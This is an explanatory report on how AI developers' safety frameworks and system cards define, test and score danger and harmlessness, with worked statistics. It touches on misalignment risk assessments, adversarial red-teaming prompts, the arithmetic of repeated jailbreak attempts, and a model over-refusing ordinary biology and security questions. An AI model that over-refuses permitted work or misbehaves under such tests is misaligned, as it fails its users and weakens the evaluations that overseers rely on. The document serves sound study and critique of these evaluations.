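# Loosely defined safety criteria and AI developers' assessments of their own systems

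## What safety frameworks and system cards are, and how they reach a verdict

The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish assessments of how dangerous those models are, mostly in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the precautions it will take once a model has them. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports the developer's safety tests and conclusions. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added the risk report, in which it periodically argues for an overall assessment of the danger its models pose.

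Most readers take away a verdict from these documents, such as that the model has not reached a threshold, that the risk is low, or that the safeguards suffice. The developer normally writes the criterion behind the verdict, picks the tests and judges the results. The criteria rest on loosely defined terms, so two careful people could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model is harmless, whether it has a dangerous capability, or whether the company has mitigated the danger adequately. A criterion's leeway is the range of verdicts it permits on the same evidence.

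### From voluntary policy to legal requirement

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, calling it the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic's original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards required for each. The company committed to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level.

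In May 2024, at an intergovernmental summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to adopt policies of this kind, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies differ more than their shared label suggests. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must take stronger precautions, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

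California law (Senate Bill 53) now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using measurable tiers of risk. Both let the developer set the thresholds. OpenAI (2026) addresses these requirements in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

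The two oldest frameworks have changed a good deal. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, the first of them a complete rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally, arguing that a developer who paused alone might let less careful ones take the lead. It also no longer lists the exact controls that future models will need. Instead, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its models will not cause catastrophe. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4, from July, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

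OpenAI's current text, the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is older, from April 2025. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, the top level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, said the company "will evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this change a rewrite. Two weeks later, OpenAI placed a model at Critical under the 2025 text. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices.

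| Developer and framework | Version and date | Risk areas | Names of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Thresholds with descriptive names; "AI Safety Levels" now refer only to existing safeguards |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025; revision announced August 2026 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High, Critical |
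| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, listed by METR in December 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Critical Capability Levels |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Listed by METR in December 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Moderate, high, critical |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Listed by METR in December 2025 | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattack; loss of control | Quantitative thresholds |

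Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have revised their frameworks since METR's survey. In the table, "misaligned" describes an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

A developer's choice of risk areas determines which verdicts it can reach. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattack, so it must say whether each major model has crossed it. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattack, but it tests for the ability and acts on what it finds. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that a large increase in capabilities had led it to withhold the model from general release and give it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

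### Who writes, approves and changes the documents

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of trustees with the power to appoint directors. For each risk report, Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders critique. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose.

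One person therefore proposes changes to the policy, makes the "judgment calls" on what it means, and shares the final say on whether a model satisfies it. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches anonymously, but these are checks on a decision that the company's own officers have already made.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, oversees the framework, can recommend changes to it, and advises on each model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. All twelve companies METR surveyed describe some form of accountability and some procedure for updating their policies.

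System cards accompany product releases. For each major deployment, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk area and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact or summarize. Anthropic's risk reports are instead due every three to six months. They cover every publicly available model and some that only employees use, and Anthropic intends them to be more thorough than its system cards. Anthropic can limit a system card to what a model is able to do, but in a risk report it must also estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

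Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a structured argument. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, two of which have subclaims. The headings express likelihood in words: models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A section on limitations follows, along with Claude's review of this assessment of its own model family.

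### The chain from a general term to a published sentence

Every verdict starts from a general term that somebody has to define. By "severe harm", OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or that does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without a figure. The definition helps determine which risks a framework covers, well before anyone tests a model. In 2025 OpenAI removed political persuasion from its framework, partly because such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm.

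The developer derives a threshold from the term. OpenAI's staff describe how a catastrophe might happen and what a model would need to be able to do to make it more likely, and the Safety Advisory Group approves the description. For biological weapons, a model reaches the High threshold, roughly, if it gives a novice real help in making a known biological agent, compared with the tools available in 2021.

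Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean having novices try to make weapons. The developer instead chooses a proxy test, a measurable task that stands in for the danger. For biology, OpenAI's tests include questions written by domain experts to check whether a model gives useful information to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A high score is evidence of the dangerous ability, but a model might answer well and still be of little help in a laboratory, or answer poorly and still be useful there.

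Developers need a cut-off to interpret a test score. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are levels of performance that suggest a model may have crossed the real threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), now superseded, shows more clearly how a developer operationalizes a term, that is, turns it into a stated measurement with a stated cut-off. It required a comprehensive assessment of a new model only if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines raw computing power with gains in the efficiency of algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training. The rule is easy to check, but its second criterion measures elapsed time because, as Anthropic admitted, it had no metric for the improvements themselves.

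The same policy had a proxy for a much larger danger, the automation of AI research. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would conclude that it had reached neither of the policy's two thresholds for automated research, because a model that failed these easier tasks was very unlikely to reach them. Success on the tasks was little evidence either way, but it required Anthropic to begin testing for the thresholds themselves.

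Staff then judge the results. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives the scores in a report and may find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. Its finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the cut-off prompts an inquiry but does not decide the outcome. It therefore matters who these staff are, and at OpenAI even this was disputed in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the *Financial Times* reported the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but that OpenAI says the team still exists.

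Executives then make the decision, and the developer publishes a sentence stating the verdict. For example, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after its models' conduct in cybersecurity tests. Readers can see that the assessment got worse, but how much worse depends on what the company means by "very".

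OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra is an example of this process. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It immediately tightened its monitoring of the model. By 1 September it had run further tests, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI chose the threshold and the tests and decided when the evidence was sufficient, and it reached a verdict against its own product.

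### Two explanations for the leeway

Developers may have loose criteria because they are convenient. A company that wants to release a model, and that controls each step from defining the criteria to publishing the verdict, has both a motive and the means to settle close calls in its own favour. Critics find support for this in the wording of the frameworks. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified". It argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not written how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

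Or the science may be too young for anyone to write a criterion that is both precise and correct. Anthropic tried more precise criteria in its 2023 policy, which called for a sixfold margin of further scaling between the models it tested and the danger level. In a review a year later, kept in its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It replaced the figure with a general requirement. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. In the same review, Anthropic admitted finishing one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, a lapse that was easy to establish because the rule set a specific number.

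Developers have been fairly open about the problem. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its July policy adds that the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Microsoft similarly defends its qualitative thresholds as flexible while understanding is still "nascent and evolving". A company that wanted loose criteria as cover would have little reason to publicise their weakness, but the criteria remain loose even when developers admit it.

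Astra's rating and the withholding of Mythos Preview show that developers sometimes report bad news about their own models. Developers may still judge the clear cases honestly and lean towards release in the close ones. Honest uncertainty and convenience can both be at work, since a real gap in measurement gives developers room to favour release. Telling the two apart requires looking at the close calls. If the uncertainty is honest, mistakes should fall in both directions, and the criteria should become more precise as the tests improve. If convenience is at work, mistakes should mostly favour release, and the criteria should loosen as models come near them.

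## The ways a safety criterion can be loose

A criterion is loose if it leaves leeway. The leeway can come from a vague word, a missing detail, the choice of test, a clause that leaves the question to somebody's judgement, or the developer's right to rewrite the criterion later. Each source needs its own fix, and a developer that fixes one may leave the others in place.

### Five kinds of looseness

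Vague words are the easiest kind of looseness to spot. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use them. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 28% to 40%, one expert might call that significant help and another might not, and neither would be misusing the word. A number would settle the matter. OpenAI's top threshold for AI self-improvement has one. It includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, but the faster pace must last for "several months", which is also vague.

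A criterion can also be incomplete even when its wording is exact. "Doubles the chance of success" is a clear phrase, but an assessor cannot apply it without an actor (whose chance is doubled), a baseline (what to compare the model with) and a confidence level (how sure to be before announcing a result). Anthropic's threshold for known weapons describes the actor, for example as someone with an undergraduate science degree, but gives no baseline. An assessor could compare the model with a library, a search engine or last year's models, and a new model may add very little over last year's. A baseline is not hard to supply. For novel weapons, in the next row of the same table, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

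Some criteria judge a model against a baseline that can change. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that Meta's threshold applies only to a model that "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor released an equally capable model, Meta's model could drop below the threshold without changing.

Even a fully specified threshold does not determine the test, so the developer can choose a proxy. OpenAI treats biological and chemical weapons as one category and prioritizes biological tests as the indicator for the whole category because, it says, biological weapons could do more harm. This reason is fair, but a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology might stay below the threshold when another defensible set of tests would have put it above. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that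 works on large-scale risks from technology, compared the frameworks in force in late 2025 and found no clear mapping from either Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds to particular tests.

In a judgement clause, the developer names the people whose opinion will settle the question. Their decision ends the argument, whereas anyone can keep disputing the meaning of a vague word. Anthropic's policy has a judgement clause on outside review, which the company must obtain when a risk report covers a highly capable model and its public version is "significantly redacted". The policy explains this phrase by what a reasonable outside researcher would consider important, but leaves the finding to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Any one of them can make the finding, so a reluctant executive cannot prevent the review alone. But if none of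 them does, an outsider who has seen only the redacted version would find it hard to show that all four were wrong.

Finally, the developer can change the criterion. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that substantially sped up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The third version removed the number and replaced the period with "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for this or for several similar changes, including xAI's replacement of "would" with "may" in a number of its promises. They also report a more troubling change at xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored above the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and the final framework, published that August, omitted the draft's thresholds. This is the pattern to expect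 if a company loosens its criteria when they begin to constrain it, though the order of events does not establish a motive.

Developers need to be able to revise their frameworks, which would otherwise soon be out of date, but outsiders need a record of each change and the reason for it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. This was a far larger change than Google DeepMind's, but Anthropic published its reasoning at length, so critics could at least respond to it.

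### One trial, four verdicts

An invented example shows how much can depend on wording. A developer recruits 100 novices and gives them a harmless laboratory task that stands in for one step in making a weapon. Fifty work with only ordinary tools, and 14 of them succeed. The other 50 also have the model, and 20 succeed.

The success rate is therefore 28% without the model and 40% with it, a difference of 12 percentage points and a ratio of 40/28, or 1.43. With groups this small, luck could account for much of the gap. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary from one trial to the next, is √[(0.28 × 0.72)/50 + (0.40 × 0.60)/50], or about 9.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −6 to +30 points, so the data are compatible with a model that slightly hinders novices and with one that helps them a great deal. If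 the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur in about one trial in five (p ≈ 0.2).

Here are four ways in which a framework might spell out "significantly help":

| Criterion | Result of the trial | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model raises the success rate by at least 10 points | 12 points | Crossed |
| The model at least doubles the success rate | 1.43 times | Not crossed |
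| The increase is statistically significant (p below 0.05) | p ≈ 0.2 | Not crossed |
| The developer can rule out an increase of 10 points | Interval reaches +30 | Cannot rule it out |

All four criteria are precise, and nobody disputes the data. If the framework contains only the vague phrase, the developer can choose an interpretation after seeing the results and defend it in good faith.

The four have no fixed order from strict to lenient. With 14 successes in the comparison group, doubling requires 28 with the model, a much higher bar than a 10-point rise. But if the task were harder, and one novice in 50 succeeded without the model and four in 50 with it, the model would have quadrupled the success rate while raising it by only 6 points. That result would meet the doubling criterion but not the 10-point one, reversing the first two verdicts.

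The size of the trial also matters. If the developer had tested 500 people in each group and found the same two rates, p would fall below 0.001 and the increase would count as significant, although the model would be no more helpful than before. A criterion that is met only by a significant result therefore favours developers who run small trials. A criterion that requires the developer to rule out a 10-point increase puts small trials at a disadvantage. With 50 people in each group, the developer could not rule it out even if 14 succeeded in both, because the interval would still extend about 18 points in each direction. Even with no difference between the groups, the developer would need about 155 people in each.

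Even with the precise wording, somebody had to decide who counted as a novice, which task to set and what tools the comparison group could use. If that group had worked with an older model and 18 of them had succeeded, the difference would have been 4 points, and the model would not have crossed even the 10-point line.

### Looseness and laxity

Laxity is different from looseness, though the two are easy to confuse. A criterion is lax if a dangerous model can satisfy it, however exact its wording. In the invented trial, a threshold of 40 points would be precise, but it would pass a model that raised novices' success rate from 28% to 66%. Real frameworks contain numbers open to the same complaint. According to the Future of Life Institute's notes, xAI's 2025 framework set its limit for loss of control at a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK.

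A loosely worded criterion can still be applied strictly. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and does not define "many" or "hardened", but the company acted on Astra before it was sure the model had reached the threshold.

A developer can fix a loose criterion by defining its terms, but it can fix a lax one only by setting a stricter threshold. Requiring every framework to contain numbers would fix looseness but might worsen laxity, since a company that has to choose a figure may choose one that is easy to meet. Still, even a poor figure lets outsiders see the problem and object, as anyone could to a limit that allows dishonesty one time in two. With a loose criterion, outsiders cannot tell whether it is lax until the developer has applied it, and then only if the developer publishes enough of the evidence.

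### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, carried out the most detailed assessment of the frameworks' wording. They scored each of the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria, in four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Within each group, they gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. Each criterion has a checklist. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the matter, 25% if it addresses it partially, 50% if it addresses it moderately, and 100% only if its treatment is exemplary. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "may consider".

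Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54%. A company could therefore score three times the median by copying provisions that its peers had already published.

These totals reflect omissions as well as vagueness, so the scores on individual criteria are more informative. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company scored above 10% for quantitative standards that its safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to defeat them. OpenAI scored only 10% for stating a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability. Its definition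 of severe harm does not include the probability of such harm that it would accept.

The study offers some evidence on whether looseness comes from immature science or from convenience. For governance, the imaginary best framework scored 75% and the median company 20%. For risk analysis, they scored 39% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have left unused the governance practices long established in banks and airlines, such as risk officers, board committees and internal audits, whereas good methods for measuring AI risks may not exist yet. If they are right, immature science explains a good part of the vagueness in the thresholds, but not why so few companies provide for independent scrutiny of the people who interpret them.

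The 54% figure may overstate what a leading developer could readily promise. Companies outside the five leading developers earned the top mark on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a company with less capable models may find ambitious promises easy to make because it seldom has to keep them.

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Its criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which developed their methods over decades, and the researchers call the benchmark aspirational. A company that scores 18% is far from mature risk management, but it is not necessarily behaving recklessly.

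Scoring also required judgement, and the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is rather loose. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), an earlier proposal with seven criteria and grades from A to F, warned that many such criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders might be inconsistent. Stelling and colleagues had two further researchers review every score, and they published their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion so that readers can check the scores. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company that came third with 24%.

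The more serious limitation is that they scored documents, not conduct, so a company's score depends on how detailed its framework is, regardless of how careful the company is. xAI earned 75% for its commitments to disclose risk assessments, although it had released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share test results. The method also cannot detect lax thresholds, so a company could get good marks for having thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

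Different methods produce different rankings. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their focus on explicit commitments, whereas other assessors also consider a company's research and its reports on particular models. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean little, but the finding that all twelve are far from the standard is much more reliable.

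Later evaluations have not changed that finding. The December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* both include a grade for safety frameworks. For the July edition, seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, and each graded only the areas they knew. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
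|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

Four other companies in the July edition (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had published no framework and received a D- or an F.

The Future of Life Institute reported in July that thresholds were still "rarely quantitative", a weakness it had noted in earlier editions. It recommended that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set measurable thresholds. Its agreement with the SaferAI study is only partly independent, because the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though the institute's own panel did all the grading.

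Anthropic's higher grade in July came after it completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, whereas the SaferAI score concerns the policy of May 2025. One reviewer judged that the company's retreat from its commitment to pause unilaterally had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the panel rated the new framework the most detailed, citing its definitions, threat modelling and provisions for outside review. A single grade can evidently rise while an important commitment weakens. The panel considered evidence up to 3 June, before Anthropic's July revision.

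Two other 2026 publications reached similar conclusions about the thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that the frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power, typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July, described companies as setting their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". It is much harder to establish whether companies follow their own frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside checks on compliance remain limited, partly because most of the frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists.

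## How harmlessness is defined and scored

Safety frameworks deal with catastrophes, but much of the harm a model could do is smaller in scale. It might give a teenager advice that worsens an eating disorder, or help a stalker find somebody's home. System cards cover such harms under harmlessness, for which developers often publish exact figures. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests in one setting and 99.53% in another. Readers can interpret these figures only if they know what the company counts as harm and how it ran the test.

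### From raters' intuitions to company policies

The term "harmlessness" comes from early research at Anthropic, where Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an AI assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". They used "harmless" to mean that the assistant should not be offensive or discriminatory, should politely refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and should take care when its advice could have serious consequences. They acknowledged that people and cultures differ over what is harmful, and that it also depends on who is using the assistant and where.

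A few months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used the idea to train a model in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and, at each step, picked the more harmful of two responses. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "harmful" meant, hoping that a large and varied set of opinions would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. The researchers' own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

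Under this kind of rating, a model could look harmless by dodging every awkward question. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. For training, they also replaced people's judgements of harm with those of an AI model, which followed a short list of principles written by the company. Those principles now defined harm, which had previously been left to the raters.

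System cards now use company policies to define what counts as harmless. Anthropic tests its models on requests that are harmful or that clearly violate its Usage Policy, the rules it sets for customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts a response as safe if OpenAI's safety policies do not disallow it. A written policy is easier to apply consistently than an intuition, but "harmless" now means something close to "within the developer's rules", and the developer can change the rules. For instance, Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked users from looking for security flaws in source code, while Claude Opus 5's let any user do so. Anthropic had a reasonable motive, since the skill is useful to defenders, but a test based on the old rule would fail some answers that a test based on the new one would pass.

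### What recent system cards count

Anthropic's main test of harmlessness uses single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The score is the share of requests to which the model responded without facilitating the harm. A matching set of benign requests on sensitive subjects measures over-refusal, the share that the model needlessly declined. Anthropic runs both sets through the API, which other companies use to build products, with no special instructions. It also runs them in the setup of claude.ai, its consumer website, with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes some on safety. Neither setup includes the further safeguards in Anthropic's live products, such as monitoring.

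To test a model in longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user with a harmful aim, and another Claude model plays that user. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Each risk area has its own grading rubric, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas.

OpenAI takes its main test from difficult conversations that users had with its models. It adopted this test because models scored so high on an older set of tests that the results no longer distinguished them well. OpenAI too runs its main test without system-level safeguards, but its separate tests for users under 18 leave the protections for teenagers switched on. Scores in the same system card can therefore describe either the model alone or the model with some of its safeguards.

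Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which is ten months older than the other two documents, reports the change in policy violations since Gemini 2.5 Pro but no absolute rate. Violations fell on text prompts and rose slightly on images. Google's staff reviewed the cases behind the increases and judged the overwhelming majority to be false alarms or not egregious. Without an absolute rate, a reader can tell that text responses improved but not how often they still violate policy. A ten-point fall, for example, could be from 12% to 2% or from 50% to 40%.

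| Model and test | What the developer counts | Result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, single harmful requests | Responses that do not facilitate the harm | 94.67% on the API; 99.53% on claude.ai | Absolute rate |
| Claude Fable 5.1, single benign requests | Needless refusals | 0% on the API; 0.34% on claude.ai | Absolute rate |
| Claude Fable 5.1, long conversations | Conversations with appropriate behaviour throughout | Generally in line with Claude Mythos 5 | Absolute rate for each risk area |
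| GPT-6 Astra, difficult conversations from real use | Responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow | Equal to or better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Absolute rate, intended for comparison with earlier models |
| GPT-6 Astra, attempts to obtain help with cyberattacks | Refusals | 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Absolute rate |
| Gemini 3 Pro, automated policy tests | Violations of Google's policies | Fewer on text, slightly more on images | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro |

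Scores are comparable only if the models took the same test in the same setting. Readers can compare Fable 5.1's 94.67% with Claude Opus 5's 96.34% because Anthropic reports both in one table, for the same requests. They cannot conclude that Fable 5.1 is safer than Astra, which scored 91.5%, because Anthropic's figure comes from plainly worded requests on many subjects, while OpenAI's comes from deliberate attempts to defeat the model's training on one subject.

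Comparing one developer's successive system cards is also risky. OpenAI advises against it because its policies, graders and datasets change. Anthropic revised its test conversations about tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 and replaced those about influence operations for Fable 5.1. The new influence set has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If a model behaved appropriately in 90% of the 160 conversations, the 95% margin of error would be about five points, and wider if conversations from the same scenario had similar results. A change of two or three points from one model to the next would therefore be weak evidence that their behavior differed.

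### The choices that move a score

Adding a system prompt can greatly change a model's ranking. On the API, Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless response rate of the five Claude models in Anthropic's table. On claude.ai, which adds a system prompt, it came within 0.01 percentage points of the highest. Its failure rate was 5.33% on the API and 0.47% on claude.ai, while Opus 5's fell from 3.66% to 1.46%. In another company's product, Claude may behave more like it does on the API, depending on the instructions that company writes.

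An assessment also depends on which model is the reference point. Claude Mythos 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, in order of release, failed on 2.91%, 3.33%, 3.66% and 5.33% of harmful requests on the API. The rate nearly doubled over the series, although there was no such trend on claude.ai. Anthropic had described Sonnet 5 as comparable to Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8. Both statements may be accurate, but a reader who saw only such comparisons would not notice a gradual decline across the family. Anthropic did report that Fable 5.1 was somewhat worse than recent models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, called that model's overall performance "broadly comparable" to Opus 5's, while noting a slightly lower harmless response rate.

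A developer also decides how many requests to include on each subject. Suppose that a model fails on 20% of requests about drugs and 1% of requests on each of 15 other subjects. If every subject has the same number of requests, the model fails on 2.2% overall. If a quarter of the requests are about drugs, it fails on 5.75%. The average also gives every failure the same weight, so a careless remark about drug use counts as much as help with a violent attack.

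Difficult requests make a test more informative, but how the developer finds them can bias comparisons between models. OpenAI built its main test around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a random 5% of requests, independently of each other. On a test built entirely from the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one about 95%. OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent ordinary use. It also says that earlier models should be expected to score low on one set of adversarial prompts, because it designed those prompts to defeat them. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra's high score on them is unlikely to be simple memorisation. But the comparison with older models still favours Astra. If OpenAI chose its cyberattack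 prompts in a similar way, the rise from 59% to 91.5% partly reflects that choice.

Scoring partial answers depends heavily on the grader's judgment. More than half of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. The model often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail meant to reduce harm. In one case it declined to state a dose for an injection and then explained how to inject more safely. Many public health workers would approve of that answer. Anthropic counted many such answers as failures, even when they discouraged drug use, because it grades conservatively to see more of the ways a model might go wrong. A more lenient grader could have erased much of the gap. Anthropic is equally strict in its new test for influence operations, where it counts partial help towards a harmful result as harmful even if the model stops before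 finishing the task.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect harmlessness score, so developers also need to report the rate of needless refusals. Anthropic reports both, and OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. On that chart, Astra improves on its predecessors on one measure without getting worse on the other. Often, improving one makes the other worse. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Of the models tested, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security work most often and refused malicious requests least often.

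But a needless-refusal rate can mislead if the test leaves out part of the product. In Anthropic's table, Claude Fable 5's rate on the API is 0.01%. Yet Vals AI, an independent testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Besides using different questions, Anthropic tested the model without its production safeguards, whereas Vals AI tested the product as sold, with filters that pass some requests to a weaker model. Vals AI then published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

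### Repeated attempts

A score based on one try for each request may say little about somebody who keeps trying. If a model fails with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one failure in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1%, this gives:

- 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% over 10 tries
- 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% over 100 tries

To keep the risk of any failure in 100 tries to 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about 0.01% per try, or one in 10,000. A model that scores 99% on single requests can therefore be easy to defeat for anyone who spends a few hours trying repeatedly.

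The calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of success, but real requests differ. At the other extreme, the model might always fail on one request in a hundred and never on the rest. Its average failure rate would still be 1%, but even after 100 tries each, only 1% of the requests would have succeeded. The formula gives the highest possible figure for someone who merely repeats requests with that average failure rate. A determined person also learns from each refusal and adjusts the next attempt, which can push the risk above the formula's result.

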